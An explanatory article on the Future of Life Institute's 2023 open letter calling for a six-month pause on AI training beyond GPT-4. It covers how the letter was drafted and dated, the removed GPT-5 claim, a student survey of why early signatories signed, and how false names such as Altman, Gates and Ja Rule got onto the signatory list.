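# The 2023 Future of Life Institute pause letter: how it was written, how signatures were gathered and how false names got on to the list

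## What the letter asked for and why its signatures mattered

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* is an open letter on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale dangers from technology, published it in March 2023 and invited the public to sign. The letter asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the leading machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio all signed. Before FLI was ready to publicise the letter, its public list of signatories also included well-known people who had not signed it.

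Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, founded FLI in 2014 with three others. When the letter came out, Tegmark was president and Aguirre was executive director. FLI's *Our people* now lists Aguirre as president and chief executive and Tegmark as chair.

The letter's point of comparison was GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released on 14 March 2023. Willison (2023), a software developer who blogs about language models, quoted OpenAI's announcement that day, which described a model that accepts text and images and answers in text. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%.

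The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) made one central demand, that all AI labs immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The letter also asked developers to work with policymakers on new regulators, the tracking of large pools of computing power and liability for harm caused by AI.

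The letter does not define "more powerful". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggests using the amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in, so that a pause could apply above some threshold. It also says that FLI did not want AI research in general to stop or products already on the market to be withdrawn.

### What the names were for

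FLI aimed this demand at "a very small pool of actors", the few companies able to train a model larger than GPT-4. Almost everyone who signed had no such training run to pause, so signing committed them to nothing. Each signature was a public endorsement, and its value depended on how other people judged it.

Most readers could not test the letter's claims themselves, and AI researchers disagreed about whether a successor to GPT-4 might escape its makers' control. But readers could look at who was worried. If Bengio wanted the work to stop, and so did Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, then the worry was at least not silly. People often judge claims about medicine and engineering by which doctors and engineers support them, and this is reasonable as long as the endorsements are real.

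The press also emphasised the well-known signatories. Fortune (2023) opened its report with Musk and Wozniak, then gave the number of signatories (more than 1,100) and listed more names. Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, one of the earliest reports, put Musk in the headline but warned that Time magazine could not verify that all the signatures were genuine. FLI also used the names in its own publicity. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, invited subscribers to join the call "alongside" Bengio, Wozniak, Musk, Russell and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

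### FLI's earlier letters

By 2023 FLI had been collecting signatures for eight years. Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) announced FLI's letter on research priorities on 11 January 2015. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by then, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The total later reached 11,251. A second letter, on autonomous weapons, has gathered 34,378 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters*. That is more than the 31,810 now on the pause letter, so FLI had handled a list of this size before.

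The earlier requests were much easier to agree to. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", which a company could support without changing any of its plans. All three co-founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, signed it, as did Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory. When LeCun's name appeared falsely on the pause letter eight years later, people who remembered his 2015 signature had some reason to believe he had signed again.

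Before the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's best-known list of signatures was the one for its *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a set of 23 principles from a conference in Asilomar, California, with 5,720 signatures. The pause letter repeats almost word for word the principle that advanced AI could bring "a profound change in the history of life on Earth". It also calls the whole set "widely-endorsed", which made the 2017 signatures part of the case for the pause.

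### What a signature can show

Readers can take a name on a public letter's signatory list as evidence that the person signed, that they agree with the text, and that they have knowledge or experience that gives their opinion weight on the subject. People tend to confuse these three things, and the arguments over the pause letter are hard to follow without distinguishing them.

Whether someone signed the letter is a matter of fact. A signature is false if someone other than the person named submitted it, whether as a joke or to mislead.

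The pause letter combined proposals for a six-month halt, a possible government moratorium and a programme of regulation with claims about where AI was heading. Anyone could submit a name through a form on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) website, but the list did not show how much of the letter each person agreed with. Someone who wanted the halt but distrusted the moratorium was listed in the same way as someone who supported both. FLI acknowledged that not all signatories agreed "a hundred percent" and said it did not think full consensus on such questions was possible. Some people signed without holding the letter to the standard of agreement. *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) reposted the text on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, where a commenter, Will Aldred, said he had signed because he thought the letter "net positive".

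A signatory's standing depends on the claim at issue. In May 2023 FLI made a PDF edition of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* with a sample of the signatories it considered most prominent. Bengio and Russell head the sample, and a professor of materials science, an emeritus professor of chemical engineering and a children's book author appear further down. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who is also in the sample, has obvious standing on the letter's question about automating jobs but less on whether engineers can control a large model. The sample contains spellings such as "Unafilliated" and "Executive Directer", which suggests that FLI printed credentials much as people had typed them.

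FLI tended to describe its signatories generously. In the newsletter, Akhil wrote of "over 5000 leading scientists" behind the Asilomar principles. An older breakdown on the principles' page lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, so about a third were specialists. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), a press release from that September, counted more than 30,000 "experts, researchers, industry figures and other leaders" under a letter that anyone could sign. Under Stein-Perlman's post, another commenter, Tristan Williams, wondered whether he should sign, or whether readers would see "Tristan Williams, Tea Brewer" and ask why he was there. Greg Colbourn replied that the more signatures the better, since a moratorium would need most of the world behind it. The pause letter was meant to serve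 as both an expert statement and a petition. Williams was thinking of the first, where a tea brewer's name would dilute the evidence, and Colbourn of the second, where it would add to it.

Even if FLI had checked every name perfectly, it would have established only that the named people signed. Readers would still have had to ask how far each signatory agreed with the letter and what each one knew. But those questions make sense only for genuine signatures, and false names are likely to mislead readers most when they belong to people with the highest standing.

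### Ways of checking a name

Organisers of open letters have four main ways to check names. A prankster could fill in a sign-up form with a famous executive's name and correct job title, and a free email address created that morning.

Under *removal after listing*, the organiser publishes names without checking them and deletes a name when someone notices a problem. Because the executive is famous, somebody will probably object within hours, but readers may have copied the page by then, and the organiser cannot delete their copies. The method works worst for obscure people, because a lecturer who never hears of the letter cannot ask to be taken off it. The pause letter's page still asks people to write in if they believe their signature is there in error, which helps only those who find out they are listed.

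*Email confirmation* requires the signer to click a link sent to the address on the form. This proves that the signer controls the address, but not who they are, so a prankster using their own address passes. It does catch mistyped addresses and automated submissions with invented ones. It also stops a prankster who enters the real address of the executive they are impersonating, unless the executive clicks the link. A university or company address is better evidence of identity, provided that somebody compares it with the name.

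With *review before listing*, a person checks each name before it is published. The reviewer can catch entries that look wrong, such as a joke job title, a head of state or the chief executive of a company that the letter criticises. But a prankster's entry may well look right, especially if the executive it names has publicly worried about AI before. Review can therefore miss false names that are plausible, though it gives the organiser time to make enquiries before publishing them. It is also slow, since one person spending a minute on each name would need about 530 hours to check 31,810 signatures.

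*Direct verification* means that the organiser confirms a signature with the named person. It is the only one of the four methods that reliably exposes the prankster, but it works only if the organiser finds the executive's contact details independently. A message to the address on the form would reach the prankster, who would confirm the signature. Direct verification takes too much work to be practical for tens of thousands of people, but not for the few dozen names that journalists are likely to print.

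The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now explains on its signatories pages that every published signature goes through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review. A "verified" mark means that FLI has also been in direct contact with the signer or can point to a public declaration of having signed. Each of these methods covers some of what the others miss. The same explanation appears with the signatories of FLI's 2015 research letter, so it describes the present system and doesn't show how FLI checked signatures when any particular letter was new.

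### The dates

FLI gave some people the letter in advance under an embargo, meaning they agreed not to publish it before a set time. Time's website dates Perrigo's report to 12:01 a.m. US Eastern time on 29 March, and Stein-Perlman's post went up three minutes later. Those times fit an embargo that ended at midnight, but the letter was already public by then.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
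| 22 March | Date that FLI prints on the letter |
| 28 March (Tuesday) | The letter circulates despite the embargo; Perrigo describes the signatory list as it stands that day |
| 29 March, 12:01 a.m. US Eastern time | Time publishes one of the first embargoed news reports |
| 29 March, morning | Fortune reports more than 1,100 signatories |
| 31 March | FLI publishes its questions-and-answers page and acknowledges false names on the list |

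*Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Bengio's institute, Mila, dates the co-signing to 29 March, and news reports agree. Many accounts nevertheless treat 22 March as the day of publication. FLI encouraged this in its September press release, which called 22 March the day of release and counted the six months from then.

The dates on FLI's letter pages are unreliable. The page for the research priorities letter is dated 28 October 2015, nine months after Galef announced it. The page for the Asilomar principles is dated 11 August 2017, although the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) had already mentioned thousands of signatories that February. Both dates are too late, but the pause letter's is too early. It may be the day FLI settled the text or began showing the letter to the people it privately invited to sign.

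Readers who take 22 March as the release date will place the letter eight days after GPT-4 instead of fifteen, and may conclude that false names were public for a week before anybody noticed. FLI attributed the false names to the letter's early appearance on social media. The earliest dated sign of that appearance is from 28 March, the day before the embargo ended.

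## How FLI wrote the letter and removed a claim about GPT-5

FLI's staff wrote the pause letter. On its questions-and-answers page, FLI said the staff had consulted AI experts such as Bengio and Russell, along with the heads of several AI nonprofits, whom it did not name. All the other signatories learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign it.

Those others include Musk. His foundation was a major donor to FLI, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), a report on four researchers who objected to how the letter used their work. If FLI's account is right, Musk had no say in the wording.

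FLI did not say which of its staff wrote the letter. Albergotti (2023) interviewed Tegmark for the news site Semafor. The headline, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, called Tegmark the author, but Albergotti wrote only that he "helped lead the effort". Tegmark said his main goal was to let people ask whether AI should slow down without fear of looking like Luddites. He did not describe the drafting.

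Bengio and Russell talked about the letter mostly as signatories. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, a post on his website, Bengio wrote that he had "recently signed" it, and Mila described it as a letter "initiated by" FLI. When the host of The New Yorker Radio Hour asked him how the letter came about, Bengio explained why ChatGPT and GPT-4 worried him but did not say who wrote what. Russell came a little closer to describing himself as one of its makers in Science Friday's *An Open Letter Asks AI Researchers To Reconsider Responsibilities* (2023), where he spoke of "the petition that we are making". He also said that the major governments had arguably supported the petition already by ratifying the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. A footnote to the letter cites the same principles as legal precedent, and Russell may have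 supplied that footnote or may just have read it.

None of this contradicts FLI's account, but "in consultation with" can mean anything from rewriting paragraphs to a phone call, and Bengio's post suggests that he would have written a somewhat different letter. In the letter, FLI asked whether we should develop "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace us. Bengio wrote that the likely danger was what careless or ill-intentioned people could do with such tools, and that he disagreed with much of the writing on long-term risks.

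### Why a pause, and why six months

FLI has been no more specific about who first proposed a pause. It came closest to an answer at a press conference with Bengio, Tegmark and Emilia Javorsky, FLI's director of multistakeholder engagements. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio, major tech leaders call for six-month pause* (2023), the panellists said that the request had come from several groups, including AI specialists who led technology companies. Tegmark said that companies felt pushed to release products too early and that none could stop alone, so each would want all of them to stop together.

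That would make the pause partly the industry's own idea. FLI had an obvious interest in saying so, since the demand looks more feasible if the companies privately want it, and BetaKit's account names no company that asked. On its own page, FLI wrote only that it believed the labs would like a pause. A public statement by OpenAI gives the letter firmer support. OpenAI had said that at some point "the most advanced efforts" might need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models. FLI quoted this and replied that the point had arrived.

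BetaKit described a six-month pause as a feasible timeline "that most stakeholders could agree to". All three panellists accepted that it might not be enough, and FLI conceded on its own page that the safety work would "undoubtedly" take longer. FLI also said that foreign competition was not a worry because nobody could catch up in six months. So the figure looks more like a judgement about what companies and governments would tolerate than an estimate of how long the work would take. That April, Altman said OpenAI had also waited six months between training GPT-4 and releasing it (SiliconANGLE, 2023), but the match may be a coincidence.

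Tegmark told Albergotti that he never expected an immediate pause, so its exact length probably mattered less to him than to readers who took the letter as a plan.

The choice of GPT-4 as the dividing line is easier to understand, because it was the most capable model on the market and a pause on anything stronger would leave existing products alone. But OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it used to train GPT-4, so if the line was defined by computation, a rival lab could not have known whether its own training run crossed it.

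### The claim about GPT-5

WIRED's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* (2023) quoted an earlier version of the letter's central demand that was four words longer but otherwise identical.

| Version | What labs should stop training |
|---|---|
| The text WIRED quoted | "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 (including the currently-being-trained GPT-5)" |
| The text on FLI's website | "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" |

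OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told WIRED that the company was not training GPT-5, and Altman later said the same by video at an MIT event in April. He said an earlier version of the letter had claimed that it was. SiliconANGLE quoted him as adding, "We are not and won't for some time." Gizmodo quoted him as calling the letter "sort of silly" in that respect.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in this denial, but the denial is consistent with the company not releasing GPT-5 until August 2025. It was also narrow, because OpenAI decides which of its models to call GPT-5 and could have been doing other work that worried FLI just as much. Altman more or less said so when he told the same audience that OpenAI was doing other things "on top of GPT-4", and that the letter had left out safety issues that still needed work, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam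 Altman*.

Others also thought that GPT-5 was under way. On 10 February, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-4, Boughedda (2023) reported in *Analysts positive on NVIDIA's ChatGPT, AI opportunity* that analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley believed OpenAI was already training GPT-5 on 25,000 graphics processors, the main chips used to train AI. On 27 March the entrepreneur Siqi Chen wrote on Twitter that he had heard GPT-5 would finish training in December, in a post that Digital Trends later reproduced. FLI may have picked up the claim from such talk, but its questions-and-answers page does not mention GPT-5.

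The best evidence for when FLI cut the words is a note at the foot of WIRED's article, timed at 10:40 p.m. Eastern time on 29 March. WIRED wrote that it had updated the story to match the letter's final version and that an earlier draft "contained an error", but did not say what the error was. An archived copy of the article still has GPT-5 in the quotation, even though it includes this note. But the error was almost certainly the GPT-5 claim, because WIRED also mentioned in the note that it had added a comment from OpenAI, and that comment included the denial.

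FLI had therefore cut the words by the evening of 29 March, and possibly well before. A forum repost from a few minutes after midnight that day has the final wording, but the poster edited the page several times afterwards. The letter is dated 22 March, but FLI may have kept editing it after that date.

It is also unclear whether the claim ever appeared on FLI's website. WIRED called the faulty text a "draft", which suggests a copy that FLI sent out under embargo. Digital Trends reported that Altman said FLI had updated the letter to remove the claim, which sounds more like a correction to a published letter. Altman's own phrase, "an earlier version", could describe either a draft or a published letter.

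### Which text people signed

WIRED said that hundreds of people had signed the letter, then quoted its GPT-5 wording. The reporter could have taken the quotation from an advance copy and the number of signatures from the website, so those hundreds may not have signed the longer version.

Some people signed early enough that the letter they saw may have mentioned GPT-5, though no public evidence shows whether it did. Ken Holstein, who studies human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, asked FLI to remove his name a day after he signed, and WIRED had recorded his request by the night of 29 March. He had therefore probably signed by 28 March, before the embargo ended. People whom FLI invited privately may have signed even earlier.

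If anyone signed the longer version, they were asking for the same thing as everyone who signed later. GPT-5 would presumably be more powerful than GPT-4, so the pause would have covered it whether or not the letter named it. But these early signers would also have endorsed a false statement about what OpenAI was doing, perhaps without noticing it. The signatory list does not separate them from the people who signed after the correction.

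With the four words included, the letter also accused OpenAI of having a training run in progress that it ought to stop. Once they were removed, OpenAI could answer that it was already doing roughly what the letter asked. Russell seemed half inclined to accept that answer. When the host of a World Economic Forum podcast suggested that no pause had happened, he called the question "up for debate" and cited, among other things, Altman's statement that OpenAI would not be training GPT-5. People who signed to stop a particular training run might have found the final letter weaker, though anyone uncomfortable with singling out one company might have preferred it.

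People who sign an open letter endorse the text they read. If the organiser edits it afterwards, the public will assume they approved the new version, which they may never have seen, and cannot check the version they did approve. This hardly matters for a typo. After a substantive change, the organiser can write to everyone who has signed, describe the change and offer to remove their names, or at the very least publish a dated correction. FLI may have written to its early signatories privately, but its page for the letter has no correction, so someone reading it today would not know that the letter ever mentioned GPT-5.

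### The drafting schedule

FLI worked quickly. The embargo ended only fifteen days after GPT-4's release, and the letter's footnotes narrow the schedule further. One cites an ABC News article of 16 March, and another cites *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on early experiments with GPT-4 that Microsoft researchers posted online on 22 March.

Unless FLI saw that paper in advance or added the reference later, it finished the text no earlier than 22 March. The letter was circulating on social media by 28 March, which left about six days to send out the finished text, gather signatures and brief journalists. The footnotes date only the finished letter, so FLI could have started consulting people earlier with a rougher draft, and it may have had the idea of a pause before GPT-4 came out.

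In online discussions, some readers who shared FLI's worries thought the letter was rushed. One complained that it asserted an "out-of-control race" without giving evidence and confused questions about how companies develop AI with questions about how they deploy it. Another pointed out that FLI had never explained what about GPT-4 made an immediate pause necessary. Some were also surprised that people who had long expected a moment of public alarm about AI did not have a better text ready. One reply was that very few people worked on AI governance, and that they had not made public campaigning a priority.

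Others defended writing the letter quickly. One commenter argued that people could forgive a rushed response because OpenAI had rushed out GPT-4. Another thought that even a much better letter would have achieved less two months later, once the shock of GPT-4 had worn off.

Tegmark's stated aim supports this defence. If he wanted to start a conversation while GPT-4 was in the news, the letter didn't need to define "more powerful", and FLI could add details later, as it did on 12 April in a set of recommendations called *Policymaking in the Pause*. Bengio also wrote that it was important to raise awareness quickly.

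But the need for speed is a poor excuse for the GPT-5 claim. FLI stated as fact something about work inside OpenAI, apparently without confirming it. The demand for a pause did not depend on the claim, and FLI could have left it out without delaying the letter.

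## What the first signatories were asked and what they agreed with

Before opening the pause letter to the public, FLI privately asked AI researchers and people in the technology industry to sign it. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study by Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, reports that FLI got signatures from "hundreds of top researchers and industry participants" this way, "weeks before the letter was published". The study is the best evidence of what the first signatories thought they were signing.

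"Weeks" is probably too long. Struckman and Kupiec date the letter to 22 March, and it asks for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March. To collect signatures weeks before 22 March, FLI would have had to circulate a letter about a model OpenAI had not yet announced. FLI apparently finished the text no earlier than 22 March, so the early signatories probably saw the final version no more than a week before the public did, though some may have seen a draft.

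The students are imprecise about dates elsewhere too. They say Tegmark gave an interview on 13 April "a month after" he signed, which would again put his signature before GPT-4's release. They also date one of their own interviews to 23 March, four weeks before any of the others.

"Hundreds" is more plausible, although no source is given for it. The list had more than 1,100 names by the morning of 29 March, but people were signing through the public form by then, so we can't tell from the total how many people FLI had invited.

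FLI offered these people a text it had already written, which they could sign only as a whole. Neither FLI's questions-and-answers page nor the students' paper quotes the invitation, so it is unclear whether FLI told signatories how much of the letter it expected them to agree with.

### The students' study

Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for an MIT course on applying data science and AI, and warn on the first page that it is not peer reviewed. They doubted that all of the letter's signatories (more than 50,000, by their count) were certain that AI threatened human existence, and wanted to know why the others had signed.

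They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find publicly, and then nearly every early signatory with a connection to MIT, because those people were more likely to receive a message from an MIT address. They sent 143 emails and got 37 contributions, a response rate of about 26%. They interviewed 21 people, and the rest filled in an online form. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, law professors and chief executives. All of them read and approved what the paper said about their views, so the quotations are probably fair.

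FLI may not have privately invited everyone in the sample. The students say only that "most" of these people were among the first to sign, and one person they quote, the former Microsoft vice president Yu-Ting Kuo, had not signed.

Struckman and Kupiec admit to "unabashed sampling bias" and explain in a footnote that they heard only from people who had signed. That would be a serious flaw in a survey of AI researchers, but it matters less for finding out what signatories believed. Other biases matter more here. About three quarters of the people they emailed did not answer, and signatories with mixed feelings may have been keener to explain themselves than those who simply agreed with the letter. The method also favoured people at MIT and academics, who tend to have public email addresses. Nearly all the conversations took place in late April and early May, after a month of public criticism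 had made it easier for signatories to say they had never believed the whole letter.

Almost none of the respondents had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not think anyone who signed would expect one. Several doubted that a pause was the right step. A large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warn about. The students give no counts for these majorities in the text, so "a large majority" of 37 people could be 25 or 35.

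Some respondents objected to much more than details. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory had not read all of the letter. Perilli told the students that he did not want OpenAI or any other company "to stop doing what it's doing". He was talking about regulation in general, but the remark is hard to reconcile with the letter's main demand that companies stop training their largest models.

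Others supported the pause the letter asked for or wanted to go further. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry at the University of British Columbia who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought it would be "particularly wise" to step back and give everybody time to breathe. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, did not think it was safe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4 at all. He argued that we should not pursue AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

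MIT News repeated WIRED's summary of the study, which said that "relatively few were actually worried about AI posing a looming threat to humanity". This fairly describes the people who replied, but a reader could easily take it as a finding about everyone who signed.

### Why they signed anyway

Every signatory the students heard from thought that companies were developing AI too fast, and none would have left its development entirely to the free market. Their other worries varied widely. Most mentioned job losses. Vardi expected more and better phishing emails, and Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, feared that criminals would clone people's voices to fake kidnappings. Phillip Isola, who works on computer vision at MIT, worried most about weapons. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was angry about how technology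 companies treat the content moderators they hire through contractors in poorer countries.

In the letter, FLI wrote about propaganda, the automation of jobs and the loss of control of civilisation. Someone who thought the last far-fetched could still find a concern they shared.

Some respondents hoped to make it easier for companies to slow down. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, did not think the companies wanted to do harm, but he thought a pause unlikely, partly because none of them trusted the others to stop. Reiner said the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". He believed they had slowed down since, but admitted that nobody could know. Perilli thought the chance to be first to build a machine with general intelligence was too tempting for a letter to make any difference.

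Winfield wanted to reach governments, and said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Alessandro Saffiotti, a computer scientist at Örebro University in Sweden, wanted to warn politicians and the public. John Edwards, an emeritus professor at Aston Business School, also signed, though he thought governments generally understood technology only as a source of tax revenue.

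The most unexpected signatories signed because they hoped to reach the public. Vardi saw the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders, some of them from industry, said that AI was too important to leave to the market. That mattered more to him than nearly everything else in it. Joe Kwon, who researches how to make models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks, even if the moratorium failed. Tegmark's view was similar, since he had not expected an immediate pause either.

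Baeza-Yates disagreed with both the letter's request and the argument for it, but he signed partly because he knew the letter could have an impact on the public "given the main signatories". He did not say which names he had in mind. If well-known names persuade other people to sign, a false one can bring in genuine signatures from people who would not otherwise have signed.

### Signatories who qualified their support in public

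Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who chaired a long-running study of AI's effects, told WIRED that he did not agree with everything in the letter and was not personally concerned about existential dangers. He wanted people to have some experience of using and misusing the current models before companies raced to build the next one. *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* had quoted him by 29 March. So at least one prominent signatory expressed the sort of view that Struckman and Kupiec later recorded before most of the criticism had appeared.

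Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that signatories "walked back their positions". It quoted two signatories on their reservations. One was Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, who told Reuters that the letter "isn't perfect, but the spirit is right". Marcus was expressing ordinary support for the letter and had not walked back his position.

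The other was Emad Mostaque, the chief executive of Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, and his case is less clear. He told WIRED that it was time to put commercial priorities aside and "take a pause for the good of everyone". On Twitter, according to Semafor, he wrote that he did not agree with everything in the letter but that the race was moving at an unsafe speed. In another tweet, quoted by Vice, he wrote that he did not think a six-month pause was "the best idea", though the letter had "some interesting things" in it. That tweet on its own seems at odds with his signing, but he may have wanted a pause of some other length or kind.

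Musk had no such doubts about the demand itself. At a technology conference in France on 16 June he said, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause", and explained that he had wanted to say for the record that there should be one. People often sign petitions that they expect to fail, though Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*, presented his remark as something of a surprise. Readers had a better reason to discount Musk's signature, because CBS News later noted that around the time of the letter he was quietly founding an AI company to compete with the ones he wanted to pause.

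### Withdrawals

Ken Holstein, a Carnegie Mellon researcher, had his name removed a day after signing. He appears to be the only person news reports identified as withdrawing. WIRED linked his decision to the debate among scientists about which demands to make. He still worried about the speed of development, and told the magazine that AI was "very much in a 'move fast and break things' phase". Winfield, who stayed on the list, used the same slogan when he explained his concerns to the students.

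Other people may have withdrawn without telling a journalist. In *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*, Kelly cited Semafor reporter Louise Matsakis, who had noticed names "disappearing" from the list after publication. But FLI was also deleting false signatures that pranksters had submitted in other people's names, so nobody can estimate the number of withdrawals from the missing names.

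### Whether signatories need to agree

Rosman defended signing the letter despite disagreeing with parts of it. "Obviously you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this", he told the students. It was enough for him that the sentiment matched his own on average. Few people agree with every sentence of a letter somebody else wrote, so most open letters would get very few outside signatures if organisers insisted on full agreement.

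People argued about the same thing under a copy of the letter that Stein-Perlman posted on LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about advanced AI. One commenter thought that because coordination was hard and time possibly short, people should support any effort "in the ballpark" of what they believed. Another thought it made little sense to read the letter literally, and took it as a way of showing that a range of people wanted slower progress.

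A third commenter liked the idea of a six-month pause but refused to sign, because the letter contained too many things they would not say themselves. For example, it called on labs and outside experts to use the pause to develop protocols that would make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and the commenter did not believe any such protocols existed. If the labs paused, agreed on some protocols and declared their systems safe, the commenter might still object. The labs could then fairly ask why the commenter had signed a letter calling for exactly this, and could stop trusting the commenter's public statements. Somebody replied that the letter asked for *at least* six months, so a person with these doubts could read it as a call for an indefinite pause. The commenter conceded the point, thought about it overnight and still declined, by then largely because they distrusted the proposal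 for a government moratorium. They would have signed a narrower letter that argued only for the pause.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, did not sign the letter. Zvi wrote in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that Yudkowsky was glad others were signing but declined because he thought a six-month pause was far too little.

By his own account, Vardi disagreed with more of the letter than the LessWrong commenter did, yet he signed and the commenter did not. Who signed therefore depended on people's views about signing open letters as well as their views about AI. The list included people who did not want the pause and left out others who wanted it or something much stricter. This makes it a poor measure of expert support for a six-month pause, and it could overstate or understate that support.

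The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not think full consensus was possible. It wrote on its questions-and-answers page that such differences were "OK" and that it was glad many leading AI scientists had signed "despite some disagreement". FLI also put a disclaimer at the top of that page saying its answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views, but the letter itself has no such disclaimer.

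FLI's reply fits people like Marcus and Rosman, who supported the general thrust and had reservations about the rest. It fits Baeza-Yates less well, because he rejected both the request and the reasons for it, which is more than "some disagreement". When WIRED reported that hundreds of prominent experts, entrepreneurs and scientists had signed a letter calling for a pause, many readers probably concluded that those people wanted a pause. The signatures were much better evidence for the weaker claim that many people who knew the field thought it was moving too fast.

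An organiser can reduce this problem by asking signatories to agree to less. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) described a statement from that May which was about the risk of extinction from AI and left out the pause. Several people who had not backed the pause signed it, including Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. But the statement did not ask any company to stop anything, and it was about the one danger that most of Struckman and Kupiec's respondents did not expect.

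## False names on the list: Altman, Gates, LeCun, Xi Jinping and Ja Rule

At least six false names got on to the pause letter's list of signatories. Five were the names of famous people who had not agreed to sign: Sam Altman, Bill Gates, Yann LeCun, Xi Jinping and the rapper Ja Rule. The sixth was Rahul Ligma, a fictional person invented by pranksters the year before. Moshe Vardi did sign the letter, although he disagreed with almost every line of it.

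### An open form under an embargo

FLI wanted to announce the letter with well-known signatories already attached, so it let people sign before the letter was public. By 28 March the list was visible and open to new signatures, although the embargo ran until midnight. Anyone with the page's address could open it, including people who had not agreed to the embargo, and someone FLI has not named shared the letter on social media before FLI was ready.

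The people FLI invited privately may have used the same form as everyone else. If so, FLI was relying on strangers not knowing where to find it.

Readers on LessWrong who were watching the list inferred that names went up without a check. One complained under Stein-Perlman's repost of the letter that FLI "didn't even have a verification hold on submitted names". Another thought that someone running the form was deleting fake entries as they noticed them. These readers were guessing from outside, but their guesses fit FLI's own account, which is that it removed false names after learning about them. Removing names after listing them is the weakest of the usual methods, and journalists were already reading the page.

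The second of those readers also assumed, understandably, that FLI had individually verified the high-profile names at the top. That was wrong on 28 March, when those names included false signatures for Altman and Gates.

It is unclear how the false names got near the top of the list. FLI staff may have moved famous names up as they came in, which would mean that somebody at FLI saw Altman's name and believed it was real. Or the website may have put the newest names first. The second explanation is more likely because Ja Rule later appeared at the top, and it seems unlikely that anyone at FLI would have moved him there on purpose. In that case, the names near the top were just the most recent entries, though readers took their position as a sign of importance.

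### Altman and Gates

Gorrell gives the fullest account of these two in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, an article for Pirate Wires, a site that covers technology and politics. He reported that both men were at the top of the list before the embargo ended. Perrigo also saw Altman's name, and wrote that it "briefly appeared then disappeared". Neither reporter gave times, so "briefly" could mean minutes or hours.

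Altman's name was the more surprising of the two. He ran the company with the most to lose from a pause, and Gorrell pointed out that Altman seemed to be telling it to stop training the rumoured GPT-5. *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* quotes an earlier wording of the letter. Anyone who saw Altman's name under that wording would have thought he was confirming that the training run existed and asking for it to end.

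Gorrell emailed FLI, apparently on the night of 28 March, to ask about both names. Aguirre replied that the signatures were "fake", and that FLI had deleted both and "tightened our vetting process" once it learned of them. There is good reason to believe that the signatures were fake, because the head of OpenAI would have been the letter's most valuable signatory, and FLI would hardly have disowned him if he had really signed.

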